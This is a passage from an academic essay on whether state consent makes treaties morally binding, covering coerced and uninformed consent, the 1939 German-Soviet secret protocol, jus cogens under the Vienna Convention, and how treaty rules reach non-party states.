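Suppose State E, a poor country, uses the banned chemical on its crops. Its largest trading partner closes its market to E until E ratifies the chemical treaty. E loses a third of its public revenue and ratifies. The treaty legally binds E, but it is less clear that E has consented in the sense the moral arguments require. Sanctions meant to bring a state into an AI treaty would raise the same doubt.

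van Rooyen compares two tests of whether a choice is voluntary. For Robert Nozick, limited options make a choice involuntary only if other people wrongfully limited them. A starving worker who takes the only job on offer therefore acts voluntarily, because the employer has done him no wrong. Serena Olsaretti disagrees, because the worker has no acceptable alternative. Van Rooyen prefers Nozick's approach but finds it hard to apply to states, since it is so unclear what rich states owe to poor ones. If E's trading partner has no duty to buy E's crops, closing the market may be a hard bargain. If it has such a duty, closing the market looks more like a robber's threat.

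According to the objection from *involuntary consent*, weak states often cannot consent even without sanctions. Van Rooyen cites David Lefkowitz's view that refusing a treaty would often harm a weak state's citizens so much that the state's consent does not count as voluntary. Van Rooyen replies that an agreement can be unfair and still be voluntary, and that cancelling every treaty between strong and weak states would leave the weak with even fewer choices. The American judge Richard Posner similarly argued that if people in desperate circumstances could always get out of their contracts, few others would make contracts with them.

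This reply works well when a state is merely poor, but less well for E, because E's trading partner created the emergency that E signed to escape. Posner's worry also would not apply to a narrower rule that cancelled only agreements obtained by deliberate threats, since other states could keep trading with E as long as they did not threaten it.

What E owes also depends on which theory explains why consent binds. On the promissory theory, E owes little to the state that extorted its promise. On the reliance theory, E may still owe something to parties that took no part in the sanctions and closed their own plants because E ratified. Besson's argument from equality gives E's ratification the least weight, because sanctions defeat the protection that consent is supposed to give weak states. So E can be obligated to some parties and not to others, although the law treats its ratification as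 equally valid towards all of them.

### Fair negotiation

Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, argues that ruling out force and fraud is not enough, because a deal without either can still take appalling advantage of one side. He starts with two people making a single bargain, which he considers fair if they have equal access to information relevant to their interests and equal opportunity to refuse or leave.

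States differ too much in population for this to carry over directly. Christiano therefore proposes that each state's bargaining power should match what its people have at stake, not what they own. Other things being equal, a state with more people should have more power. A poor country may deserve more weight, because a modest gain from trade could decide whether it can afford primary schools. He also requires consenting states to be highly representative of their people.

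His main example is the founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s. Its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, worked by consensus, so every member had a veto. Many developing countries opposed new rules on intellectual property and services. The United States and the European Community, which together produced about half of the world's output, in effect threatened to leave the old agreement and re-form it with the new rules. The other members could accept the whole package or lose what they had gained in about forty years of negotiation, and they accepted. Developing countries benefited, but rich countries took most of the gains, and some economic models predicted short-run losses for a few poor countries.

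The example shows why fair bargaining between states is difficult. The states with the most at stake should have the most influence, but the state that would lose least by walking away usually gets its way. Christiano thinks that coalitions of poor states and open multilateral conferences can reduce the imbalance. In his later *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), he concedes that removing it would require a redistribution of wealth that existing institutions cannot carry out.

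Christiano holds that unfairness can weaken an obligation without cancelling it. His account therefore avoids voiding every treaty that falls short of these conditions, in which case few would survive. He compares an exploitative agreement to one between a drowning swimmer and a rescuer who could easily save him but first demands a very high price. A swimmer who agrees has little obligation to pay. A treaty can fall anywhere between this case and a bargain among equals, and a judgment of degree fits the WTO better than a verdict of valid or invalid.

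Lefkowitz doubts that legitimacy depends on fair agreement. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016), he argues that Christiano "makes the perfect enemy of the good". National officials generally know little about people abroad and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens. Rules made in an imperfect negotiation may correct some of this bias, which would give them authority under Raz's service conception. To identify such rules, Lefkowitz borrows a standard from Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane. An international institution should not persistently violate basic human rights or act against its declared aims, and outsiders should be able to inspect its work and hold it to account.

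Christiano accepts that institutions can have authority of this kind but considers it weaker. If an institution usually gives good directives, he asks, why not follow only the good ones? He also adapts Bernard Williams's story about George, a chemist who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run their weapons factory because a more committed chemist would otherwise run it better. George can stay in the job and slow production only if he treats his orders as binding. He does more good by obeying, but the Nazis still have no rightful authority over him.

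Lefkowitz can answer that a deeply unjust regime gives its subjects no reason to trust its judgment, so we can infer little about decent institutions from George's case. Lefkowitz's argument for obeying imperfect rules is persuasive where a government is likely to be biased. But it does not show that the poor states that joined the WTO gave valid consent. If they should follow its rules because the rules improve on their own judgment, their signatures are no longer the main reason to comply.

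Christiano's condition about information leads to the objection that some states' consent is *uninformed*. Rich states bring teams of lawyers and economists to trade talks, while a poor state may send one delegate or share one with its neighbours. Van Rooyen replies that a state needs to know only the essential facts about what it is signing, which the treaty text normally supplies. Governments are responsible for finding out the rest, though others must not deceive them. He worries that refusing to recognise a poor state's consent would treat it like a child.

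He extends this reply to treaties that let an institution make further rules later, such as those of the European Union. In his view, a state that knows it is accepting unknown obligations has given informed consent. That seems right for a well-advised government, but a government can have access to a text and still not understand it. According to Christiano, poorer countries did not realise how weak the WTO's promised limits on farm subsidies were, although these limits were much of what they hoped to gain. This does not amount to fraud under Article 49, but it casts doubt on whether they knew what they were getting in return for their consent.

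### Unelected governments

Even when treaty negotiations are free, informed and fair, it can be unclear who agreed to the treaty. This is the objection from *unauthorised consent*, the one van Rooyen takes most seriously. Some treaties, such as the statute of the International Criminal Court, impose duties on individuals directly. Others affect them through taxes, closed factories and lost jobs. One person cannot normally consent for another without authority to do so, and citizens have not given their governments anything like a power of attorney.

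Van Rooyen argues that valid consent depends on democracy. Voters authorise their representatives to use their own judgment in foreign affairs, so a citizen can have authorised a treaty that she opposes. As well as holding elections, a government must protect minorities and answer for its foreign policy, and its citizens need free speech, an independent press and enough information to argue about what it does. He accepts that very few states meet this standard, and that most international law therefore lacks legitimacy in relation to the states that do not.

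None of this affects a treaty's validity. Article 46 refers to a state's own rules about who may conclude treaties, so a dictator who follows a constitution he wrote himself is competent to conclude one.

The best moral reply comes from the reliance theory. If a military junta ratifies a ban on nerve gas and its neighbour destroys its own stocks in response, the neighbour has a claim to the junta's compliance. If the junta also ratifies a treaty against torture, a theory that made the treaty worthless would not help the people who most need it. The case is different if the junta signs over the country's copper for ninety years in exchange for weapons, because the people who lose the copper did not authorise the sale and the buyer knew it was dealing with a junta. Authorisation matters most when a treaty gives away what belongs to the people, and least when it protects them or stops their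 government from harming others.

### Governments of the past

In 1977 the communist governments of Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, and its first democratically elected government terminated the treaty in 1992. Czechoslovakia dissolved at the end of that year. Hungary argued, among other things, that the political upheaval had released it from the treaty. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1997 because the old political system had not been an essential basis of the parties' consent to the dams. The treaty remained in force between Hungary and Slovakia, although Slovakia had not been an independent state when the governments signed it.

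Hungary's position follows from the ordinary rule that a new government inherits its state's commitments. Slovakia's is stranger, because it was a new state bound by another state's signature. Craven explains that treaties settling boundaries or creating a regime over territory generally pass to new states, even if the original consent was defective. For other treaties, a 1978 convention on state succession lets former colonies choose whether to take part. The French lawyer Paul Reuter thought that commitments should pass to a new state if it had helped make them. The convention's drafters found that they could not measure participation without being arbitrary, so they relied on whether the territory had been a dependency.

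It is harder to explain why a state's present citizens should be bound by treaties that earlier generations made. In discussing bargaining power, Christiano holds that it is unreasonable to hold later generations responsible for the bad economic policies of earlier ones. The same seems true of bad treaties. One reply is that later generations also inherit what their state received in exchange, including other states' promises, and cannot reasonably keep these benefits while refusing the obligations. Another is that later generations can leave treaties they dislike, so staying in shows some acceptance.

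The second reply works only if a state can leave the treaty. Under Article 56, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Later generations under such a treaty are in much the same position as Hume's passenger, who woke up at sea. Van Rooyen thinks that consent to an arrangement one can never leave is invalid, as consent to slavery would be, because it does not stay voluntary. Applied strictly, this view would undermine most boundary treaties, which are meant to be permanent. Few people want to reopen those treaties, and their continuing force is better explained by the fact that settled borders help to keep the peace, whoever agreed to them.

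## Whether consent can bind a state to a wrongful treaty

Suppose a treaty has none of the defects that can invalidate consent. Nobody threatened, bribed or deceived anyone, and both governments understood every clause. If consent is enough to bind a state, the treaty binds its parties even if it requires them to do serious wrong.

### The secret protocol of 1939

On 23 August 1939 the German and Soviet foreign ministers, Joachim von Ribbentrop and Vyacheslav Molotov, signed a treaty in Moscow in which their states promised not to attack each other for ten years. The two governments published the treaty but kept secret an accompanying protocol that divided the countries between them into two spheres of influence. It put Finland, Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere and Lithuania in the German one. It split Poland along the rivers Narew, Vistula and San, and left open whether a Polish state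 should survive.

Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and the Soviet Union followed on 17 September. By then the German army had overrun the Polish city of Brest, which lay on the Soviet side of the line. On 22 September the Germans handed the city over to the Red Army, as the two governments had agreed.

Germany and the Soviet Union consented to this bargain about as freely as states ever do. Both were great powers, and the Soviet government had alternatives, since it had been negotiating with Britain and France at the same time. Neither government was democratic, but Poland would have been no better off if two democracies had agreed to the same partition with the approval of their parliaments.

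The protocol could not bind Poland, which was not a party, but it is unclear whether it bound Germany and the Soviet Union to each other. For example, would Germany have broken an obligation to the Soviet Union if the German army had given Brest back to the Poles?

### Three positions

Van der Vossen's *Consent to Unjust Institutions* (2021) examines three positions on whether people can bind themselves to obey unjust governments. He writes about citizens, but the positions also apply to treaties.

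The *exclusion* position is that no obligation arises. The political philosopher John Rawls held that nobody can acquire an obligation to "autocratic and arbitrary forms of government", and that attempts to do so are void from the start. He reasoned that extorted promises do not bind, and that unjust institutions are themselves a kind of extortion. On this view, Germany had no obligation to the Soviet Union.

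On the *balancing* position, which van der Vossen takes from A. John Simmons, consent to a wrongful treaty creates an obligation, but other moral considerations may outweigh it. Consent is always a reason to perform the treaty, and injustice is always a reason not to. On this view, Germany did owe the Soviet Union the city, but the Poles' right to it mattered far more.

Van der Vossen defends the *limitation* position, which holds that consent can create obligations even to unjust parties, but never obligations to act unjustly. On this view, Germany could have owed the Soviet Union the return of a stray ship, but not a Polish city.

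All three positions imply that Germany should not have handed over Brest. They differ over whether the Soviet Union had any claim to the city, and over how much of an agreement remains binding when part of it is wrongful.

Exclusion has trouble explaining why harmless promises to bad people bind. Simmons pointed out that an extorted promise does not bind because the promisor did not make it freely, whatever the recipient's character. Someone who freely promises to meet a villain for lunch ought to turn up. States make such promises too. In October 1943 Britain and Germany exchanged sick and wounded prisoners through the Swedish port of Gothenburg. If Britain had taken its own men home and kept the Germans, it would have broken its word, even though it had given it to Hitler's government.

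The legal philosopher Chaim Gans defends exclusion on different grounds. He argues that a promise to a villain covers one act, whereas a duty to obey an institution lets it keep creating new duties, a power that an unjust institution will abuse. This worry applies most clearly to treaties that let someone issue orders later, such as an alliance whose leading member decides when the others go to war. But as van der Vossen replies, the danger arises only if the duty to obey covers unjust orders. If it never does, a state can join the alliance and still refuse an order to attack a neutral neighbour.

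Balancing a treaty's injustice against the duty to obey it is attractive because nearly every treaty contains something unfair, and it would be odd if each unfair clause released the parties. Van der Vossen objects that this goes wrong when small injustices add up. If a government takes one dollar from every citizen to enrich the president, each payment is too small a wrong to outweigh a serious duty to obey, but together they fund a grave abuse.

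Suppose fifty states agree by treaty that each will dump a few barrels of toxic waste every year off the coast of a state that is not a party. If each state balances its duty to keep the treaty against the harm its own barrels do, it would seem obliged to dump them, because that harm is small. Yet together the parties would ruin the coastal state's fishery. A defender of balancing can answer that each state knows what the others will do, so it should count its part in the joint harm and not only the effect of its own barrels. This answer seems fair, so the case for rejecting balancing has to rest on something else.

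### Whether a partner in wrongdoing has a claim

Van der Vossen's main argument uses an example of two bank robbers. Andy plans a robbery and promises Ben half the money, then runs off with all of it. If Andy's promise created an obligation, it also gave Ben a right to half. But Ben has no right to any of the money, because it belongs to someone else. If Andy decides to return it, he does not have to weigh Ben's claim against the bank's, and there is no reason to regret that Ben gets nothing.

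In September 1939 Germany held Brest much as Andy held the money. It had taken the city by force and promised it to its partner, the Soviet Union. On the balancing position, returning the city to the Poles would have overridden a genuine Soviet right, and Germany might have owed the Soviets an apology or compensation. It is hard to believe that Germany would have owed them either.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *aggravation principle* is one way to test for such a claim. Under this principle, a person's claim that someone else do something is stronger the worse off the claimant would be if it were not done. Suppose Ben will suffer terribly without his half. If he had a claim, it should override the bank's once his suffering is bad enough, since the bank is rich and would hardly notice the loss. Van der Vossen thinks it never does, which suggests that Ben had no claim.

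The Soviet government later defended its annexations as a buffer against a German attack, which came in June 1941. The Soviet Union's need for a buffer, however great, could not have turned Germany's promise in the protocol into good title to Brest, a Polish city.

The test is not quite conclusive. A defender of balancing can say that some rights are so strong that no need outweighs them, so Ben's claim grows with his need but never prevails. If Ben is starving, somebody may also owe him food, but he would have that claim even if Andy had promised him nothing. And the defender still has to say that Ben loses something he was entitled to when the bank gets its money back, which is the least plausible part of the position.

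Van der Vossen argues that even if Andy cannot return the money to the bank, he should try the bank's depositors and, failing that, probably a charity, rather than pay Ben. The Soviet government relied on a similar excuse, that the rightful claimant was gone, when it announced on 17 September that the Polish state had ceased to exist and that Soviet treaties with Poland had therefore lapsed. Even if the state had ceased to exist, the inhabitants of Brest were still there, and they had a far better claim than either army to decide the city's future.

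Ben does have some complaint, because Andy deceived him. This matters for the theory that treaties bind because other states rely on them. Germany had led the Soviet Union to expect that it would get Brest. If disappointing that expectation would have been wrong, the reason would have been that Germany had deceived the Soviet government, and handing over other people's homes could not have put that right. At most, Germany owed the Soviet government a warning that it would not hand Brest over. A reliance theorist therefore has to say which expectations count, and that requires looking at what the parties agreed to do.

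The two governments treated their claims as property. At the end of September 1939 they revised their agreement and moved Lithuania to the Soviet sphere, except for a strip in the southwest that was to go to Germany. The Soviet army occupied the strip anyway in June 1940, and in January 1941 Germany gave up its claim for 7.5 million gold dollars. On the balancing position, Germany was selling a real but heavily outweighed right, while on the limitation position it had nothing to sell because the land belonged to neither party.

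### Content-independence and its limits

An obligation to perform a treaty is supposed to be content-independent, so State A must meet the chemical treaty's deadline simply because it agreed to do so. But if A can't know whether it is bound until it checks whether the treaty is just, the obligation may seem to depend on content. Gans thinks that views like the limitation position misunderstand what a duty to obey is.

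Van der Vossen answers with a distinction from the political philosopher Laura Valentini. An obligation is *content-independent* if its binding force does not come from the merits of the required act. It is *content-insensitive* if it binds no matter what the act is. An obligation can have the first property without the second. If someone promises to help a friend repair a car and the friend asks for a wrench, the promise is the reason to hand it over. But it does not oblige the helper to buy an expensive new part, because both understood that the promise did not extend that far.

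Suppose the chemical treaty also required A to imprison the engineers at its plants to keep them from taking their skills abroad. A would have to close the plants by the agreed date because it ratified the treaty. It would not have to imprison the engineers, for a different kind of reason, which is that doing so would wrong them.

This shows only that promises can have moral limits. To show that they do, van der Vossen relies on a principle about transferring rights. Applied to Brest, his argument runs as follows:

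1. A treaty gives a party a right to something only if another party's consent transfers that right.
2. Nobody can transfer a right that they do not have.
3. Germany had no right to dispose of Brest.
4. So Germany's consent to the protocol gave the Soviet Union no right to Brest.

The first step is the weakest when the argument is applied to treaties. Van der Vossen accepts that people can sometimes acquire rights from someone who never held them, as when a judge awards damages to a plaintiff. If a treaty is a promise, it may also create a new right rather than transfer an existing one.

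But the limit can be justified without the idea of transfer. If states can bind themselves because the power to do so is valuable, as on Joseph Raz's account, that power need not cover everything. It is hard to see the value in letting one government give another a moral claim to a third country's cities.

The limitation position must also account for acts that are normally unjust but justified in the circumstances. Closing A's plants will put thousands of people out of work, which would be wrong without a good reason. If ending the poisoning is a good enough reason, A has a right to close them and can bind itself to do so. Van der Vossen therefore applies the limit only to acts that are unjust *all things considered*. This brings back much of the weighing that Simmons recommends, but the weighing now determines whether A has an obligation at all. If the act is unjust, the other parties have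 lost nothing they were entitled to.

A more practical objection is that governments disagree about justice. If each may ignore whatever it considers unjust, a treaty settles very little. Van der Vossen considers the same worry about soldiers, who cannot debate every order. Military law generally requires obedience except in extreme cases. Canada's code of conduct, for example, exempts orders so clearly unlawful that they would shock the conscience of any reasonable person. Van der Vossen replies that when discipline really requires obedience to a somewhat unjust order, obeying may be right overall, in which case the limit does not apply.

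The reply also works for treaties whose parties share a pressing need for common rules, but it leaves open who decides whether the need is great enough. A government that wants to escape an inconvenient treaty will be tempted to find it unjust. The limitation position cannot prevent this, and its defenders can say at most that such a government is mistaken.

### Wrongs to outsiders and wrongs at home

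The 1939 protocol is an easy case for a limit on consent because it wronged outsiders. Neither party had authority over the Poles or the Latvians, so neither could consent on their behalf. Van Rooyen discusses such harm separately from treaties in which a state harms itself, and proposes an international "harm principle" to better protect third parties.

A state has much more freedom to accept burdens on itself. Van der Vossen notes that many acts that would be unjust without consent are just with it, which is why a gift is not a theft. A people that votes to sell its fishing rights cheaply, or to give up its independence and merge with a neighbour, may be making a mistake, but a treaty can still bind it to the bargain because what it gives up is its own.

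Harm to a state's own people cannot always count as self-harm, though. Suppose the government of State F, in return for a loan, agrees to make the inhabitants of a mining district work without pay for a foreign company. The miners are F's citizens, but their position is much like that of the Poles in 1939, because other people are bargaining over what belongs to them. This would be true even if F were a democracy. A majority has no right to enslave a minority, so its government cannot give a company that right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan, John Tasioulas and Liam Murphy all hold that a treaty requiring human rights abuses would not be "even presumptively binding". On this view the treaty creates no obligation, whereas on the balancing position it creates one that the abuses would have to outweigh.

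Whether the victims authorised the burden, and were in a position to do so, therefore matters more than whether they live inside the parties' borders. Some cases remain difficult, such as when F agrees to repay its loan so quickly that it must close its rural hospitals. This is less plainly a violation of anyone's rights than forced labour is, and voters may have approved the loan. But the patients who lose their hospitals may have voted against it, and some will die. Whether F is obliged to repay on schedule depends on what health care a government owes its citizens, which a theory of consent cannot settle.

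### From forbidden treaties to jus cogens

Interwar lawyers had cases like F's hospitals in mind when they began to argue that some treaties are void because of what they require. The most influential was the Austrian Alfred Verdross, whose 1937 article *Forbidden Treaties in International Law* argued that a treaty is immoral, and therefore void, if it prevents a state from performing its basic tasks, such as keeping order, defending itself and caring for its people. In *Jus Dispositivum and Jus Cogens in International Law* (1966), Verdross recalled trying to prove that even international law contains "norms with which treaties must not conflict".

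Verdross's argument had an obvious political use. The peace treaties after the First World War had taken territory from Germany and Austria, limited their armies and made them liable for reparations. *Challenging the Paris Peace Treaties, State Sovereignty, and Western-Dominated International Law* (Lange, 2018) shows that his writings were closely connected with the campaign by German and Austrian lawyers to overturn these treaties. The campaign extended beyond nationalists, since many pacifists also thought the Treaty of Versailles unjust. After 1945, Soviet lawyers used jus cogens to attack Western military and economic integration, and newly independent states used it to distance themselves from law that Western powers had made.

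This history helps explain why some governments were nervous when the doctrine came before the Vienna conference of 1968 and 1969. *Conflict with a Peremptory Norm of General International Law* (1969) records the fear that the doctrine could give states a pretext for escaping their treaties. The history does not show that the doctrine is false, however. Two years after Verdross's article appeared, Germany itself signed one of the clearest examples of a treaty that ought to be void.

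Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a jus cogens norm when the parties conclude it. Under Article 64, an existing treaty that conflicts with a new jus cogens norm becomes void and terminates when the norm emerges, but it counts as valid until then.

Under Article 71 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a treaty was void from the start because it conflicted with a peremptory norm, the parties must undo, as far as possible, the effects of what they did in reliance on the conflicting provisions, and bring their relations into line with the norm. If a treaty becomes void later because a new peremptory norm emerges, the parties no longer have to perform it. They keep the rights they gained under it, unless keeping them would itself violate the new norm.

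The fullest modern account is the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022). The Commission is a body of legal experts that the General Assembly elects, and its conclusions do not bind states by themselves. Orakhelashvili, in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, regards most of the 23 conclusions as "obvious restatements" of the Commission's earlier work, including the work that led to the Vienna Convention. An annex lists eight examples of jus cogens norms:

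- the prohibition of aggression
- the prohibition of genocide
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the prohibition of slavery
- the prohibition of torture
- the right of self-determination

If two states signed the 1939 protocol today, it would conflict with the first and last items on this list. It would be void under Article 53, and Article 71 would require them to withdraw from whatever they had taken. Poland would not need Article 53 to be free of the protocol. What the article adds is that the two partners would have no legal claims against each other under it, which is the result that the exclusion and limitation positions recommend. (The ban on aggression would also matter for an AI treaty that provided for force against non-parties.)

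The protocol's legal status is less certain. The Convention does not apply to treaties older than itself, and the International Law Commission quotes its 1966 statement that Article 53 has no retroactive effect. To prove that the protocol was void when the ministers signed it, a lawyer would have to show that general international law already contained a ban on aggression that states could not set aside by treaty. Germany and the Soviet Union had both joined the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact, in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy, but few lawyers in 1939 thought a treaty was void because it breached the Pact.

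Governments have judged wrongful treaties by later standards. In 1963 the Netherlands told a United Nations committee that states had come to regard the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Germany, as contrary to international public order. The Soviet Union denied for decades that its 1939 pact with Germany had a secret protocol. In December 1989 its parliament admitted that the protocol existed and declared it invalid from the moment it was signed.

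### Why a void treaty cannot be saved in part

A wrongful treaty often contains harmless promises too, and under the limitation position these remain binding. Van der Vossen imagines a volunteer who joins a fire brigade knowing that its officers also order members to kick cats for online videos. The volunteer is still obliged to obey orders that save lives and homes, but he has no obligation to kick a cat.

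Article 44(5) forbids separating the provisions of a treaty that is void under Article 53, so the harmless clauses fail along with the wrongful one. If two states agree in one treaty to share flood warnings and to return each other's escaped slaves, both promises are void. In this respect the law resembles a version of exclusion based on the treaty itself rather than the character of the parties.

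Under the rule, the effect on the agreements of August 1939 would depend on whether the public treaty and the secret protocol were a single treaty. If they were, the promise by Germany and the Soviet Union not to attack each other was also void, and Germany did not breach it by invading in 1941. The invasion would still have been illegal, because Germany had renounced aggressive war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact. The people a harmless clause protects will often, but not always, have some other protection of this kind.

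The rule can be defended as a deterrent, because it gives states that want the useful parts of a bargain a reason to leave out the wrongful parts. They can also agree on the useful parts again in a new treaty that omits the wrongful ones. The International Law Commission requires the parties to undo only what they did under the offending provisions, so the states in the example would have to free the people they had returned but could keep their flood records.

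The law is more lenient when the peremptory norm emerges after the treaty. Under Article 44(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the rest of the treaty can survive if it can operate without the offending provisions, if those provisions were not an essential basis of the parties' consent, and if continuing to perform the rest would not be unjust.

In the *Aloeboetoe* case (1993), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered a 1762 peace agreement between the Dutch and the Saramaka, a people in Suriname descended from escaped slaves. The Dutch recognised the Saramaka's freedom, and in return the Saramaka undertook to capture other runaways and send them back to slavery. The agreement was invoked in a dispute over reparations, and the court said that, if it was a treaty, it was void because it conflicted with a later jus cogens norm.

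If the 1762 agreement was a treaty and Article 44(3) applied, the Dutch recognition of Saramaka freedom might have ended along with the promise to return runaways, because the Dutch would probably not have made peace without that promise. But Article 71 would have let the Saramaka keep the freedom they had already gained under the treaty, because that freedom does not conflict with the ban on slavery.

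### How much of the moral limit jus cogens covers

Jus cogens, the set of norms that no treaty can override, covers the clearest cases of a treaty being too wrong to bind a state. In 1951 the International Court of Justice wrote that genocide "shocks the conscience of mankind", which is close to Canada's test for orders that soldiers must refuse. The norms protect a state's own people as well as outsiders, so they rule out both F's bargain over forced labour and the partition of Poland.

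But the 1762 agreement also shows how far law and morality can differ. On the limitation position, the Saramaka never had an obligation to return anyone to slavery, because nobody ever had a right to enslave the runaways. In law, the obligation was valid until states accepted the ban on slavery as jus cogens, a norm from which they could not depart. The International Law Commission says that obligations under such a treaty are "fully valid and applicable" before that point. Because a new norm of this kind needs acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states, the law may not recognise a wrong until long after it was committed.

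Even where states have recognised a peremptory norm (jus cogens), a treaty is void only if it conflicts with that norm, and a conflict can be hard to establish. In 1979 a legal adviser at the US State Department argued that a treaty between the Soviet Union and Afghanistan would be void if it did support the Soviet intervention there. In 1992 Australia accepted that its treaty with Indonesia over the seabed off East Timor would be invalid if it conflicted with the right of self-determination. In both cases the main dispute was whether the treaty conflicted with a norm. The International Law Commission also recommends reading treaties, as far as possible, so that they comply with jus cogens, which makes a finding of conflict less likely.

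States have rarely relied on Article 53. The International Law Commission says this is because states generally do not make treaties that conflict with jus cogens. The 1939 protocol suggests another reason. Two governments that make such an agreement are likely to hide it, and neither will complain while it serves their purposes.

A state also cannot declare a treaty void and immediately stop performing it. The Commission recommends that it notify the other states concerned in writing and normally wait at least three months for objections. If another state objects and they cannot settle the matter within twelve months, the objecting state can offer to take it to the International Court or another body that makes binding decisions. The first state should then wait for the outcome before it acts. This procedure is a sensible guard against states using invalidity as a pretext for leaving a treaty,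 but it could be a poor rule for a state whose treaty requires it to torture someone next week, since morally that state should refuse at once.

Jus cogens is narrow partly by design, and there is a good case for keeping it so. States often judge their own disputes, so a broad legal rule against unjust treaties would help a government that wanted to escape a fair one. This is a reason for the law to stop short of the moral limit, but it does not imply that the moral limit is as narrow as jus cogens.

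Many wrongful treaties remain valid as a result. The fifty states' agreement to dump toxic waste off another state's coast does not clearly conflict with anything on the list. General international law restricts such pollution, so the parties may be legally responsible to the coastal state, but this does not make their agreement void. A party that refused to dump its barrels would breach the treaty, even though dumping them would wrong the people who fish there. On the limitation position, the refusing state owes the other parties nothing, though they might still have a legal claim against it.

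## How treaty rules come to bind states that never joined

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, State C owes nothing under the chemical treaty unless it consents. Klabbers (2025) argues in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing* that the Convention's drafters knew private law better than public law and so treated treaties as contracts rather than legislation. Article 34 fits that model, since a contract does not normally impose duties on third parties. But a treaty rule can still come to apply to C if C accepts it separately, the Security Council imposes it, or it becomes customary law. Some lawyers also think a few treaties create arrangements that every state must respect.

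### Accepting a duty or a right

Under Article 35, a treaty clause places a duty on an outsider only if the parties intend it to and the outsider expressly accepts the duty in writing. Suppose C wants to keep its plants but also wants to convince its neighbours that it is not exporting the chemical. The treaty lets non-parties accept inspections, and C does so in writing. C must then admit inspectors, but it need not close its plants. When the International Law Commission drafted the article, it explained that such a duty comes from a second agreement, between the outsider and the parties, so C is bound by its own consent, just as A is by ratifying the treaty.

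Article 75 of the Convention leaves room for an exception in which an aggressor state may acquire treaty obligations it has not accepted, through measures taken under the United Nations Charter. Follesdal argues that aggressors can be held to peace terms because they have no acceptable reason to refuse them, since they were never entitled to continue the aggression.

The rule for rights is looser than the rule for obligations. Under Article 36, parties can give a right to one outsider, a group or all states, and an outsider is presumed to assent unless it indicates otherwise. If the chemical treaty promised cleaning equipment to every state with poisoned soil, C could claim the equipment without first accepting in writing. Members of the Commission disagreed about whether such a right exists as soon as the parties grant it or only once the outsider accepts it, and the presumption let them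 leave the question open. In practice, C's power to decline is its protection, since its silence does not show that anyone in its government has considered the offer.

Article 36 requires a state that exercises a right to meet the treaty's conditions for doing so, which means that presuming the state's assent may not be harmless. If only states that report their stocks can have the equipment, C must report its stocks to get it. C then takes on a burden by its conduct rather than in writing, although it can avoid the burden by not taking the equipment.

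Article 37 of the Vienna Convention makes duties harder to change than rights. The parties cannot alter C's duty to admit inspectors without C's consent, unless they and C agreed otherwise. They can withdraw the offer of equipment, unless they intended withdrawal to require C's consent.

The Permanent Court of International Justice had considered both the duties and the rights of states outside a treaty in the *Free Zones* case of 1932. Treaties of 1815 and 1816 had created free zones around Geneva by keeping customs posts back from the border, so that the city could trade freely with the surrounding countryside. The parties to the Treaty of Versailles declared this arrangement out of date and left France and Switzerland to settle a new one. France later moved its customs posts up to the border and argued that Versailles had abolished the zones. Switzerland, which was not a party to Versailles,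 had accepted part of the relevant article but had said it did not agree to abolish the zones. The judges held that the article bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it, and ordered France to move its posts back.

The judges also found that Switzerland had taken part in the old arrangement, so they did not need to decide whether a treaty can give rights to an outsider. They added that it can if the parties meant to create a right and the outsider accepted it, but that nobody should lightly presume that intention.

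### Decisions of the Security Council

Under Article 25 of the Charter, members of the United Nations agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council can therefore impose treaty rules on members that never ratified the treaty. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all members to criminalise the financing of terrorism and to freeze terrorists' assets. It took many of these duties from a 1999 convention that only four states had ratified by then.

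Lebanon's government signed an agreement with the United Nations to create a tribunal for the murder of Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister, but the speaker of parliament refused to convene a session to ratify it. In 2007 the UN Security Council decided that the agreement's provisions would enter into force anyway.

Lebanon had accepted the Security Council's powers when it joined the United Nations in 1945, but this was consent to the Special Tribunal for Lebanon only in a weak sense, since Lebanon's own constitutional process had not approved the agreement to create the tribunal. This kind of consent also binds states very unequally, because the Charter lets each of the Council's five permanent members veto any decision to impose a treaty on it.

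States outside the United Nations have not accepted even the Council's procedure. Article 2(6) of the Charter requires the organisation to ensure that non-members act in accordance with its principles, as far as is necessary for peace and security. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen read this as a claim to make law for non-members. On a more modest reading, the article imposes a duty only on the organisation, and general international law determines the duties of non-members.

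Switzerland did not join the United Nations until 2002. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on Rhodesia in 1966, the Swiss government replied that as a neutral state it could not submit to them. It nonetheless restricted trade with Rhodesia so that nobody could use Switzerland to evade the sanctions, and stressed that it did so without recognising any legal obligation.

In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice agreed that Article 25 of the UN Charter does not bind non-members. But it held that no state, member or not, could treat South Africa's continued occupation of Namibia as lawful. The Security Council's decision could therefore change a legal situation that non-members had to take into account. The UN now has 193 member states, so this question affects very few governments.

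### West Germany and the North Sea

A treaty rule can bind a state that never decided to accept it if the rule becomes custom. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention confirms that the rules on third states do not prevent this. The leading case began in the 1960s, when West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands disagreed over how to divide the North Sea's continental shelf. Under Article 6 of a 1958 convention, neighbours that cannot agree must use a line equally distant from their coasts, unless special circumstances justify another. West Germany's coast curves inwards between those of Denmark and the Netherlands, so these lines would have given it only a small share.

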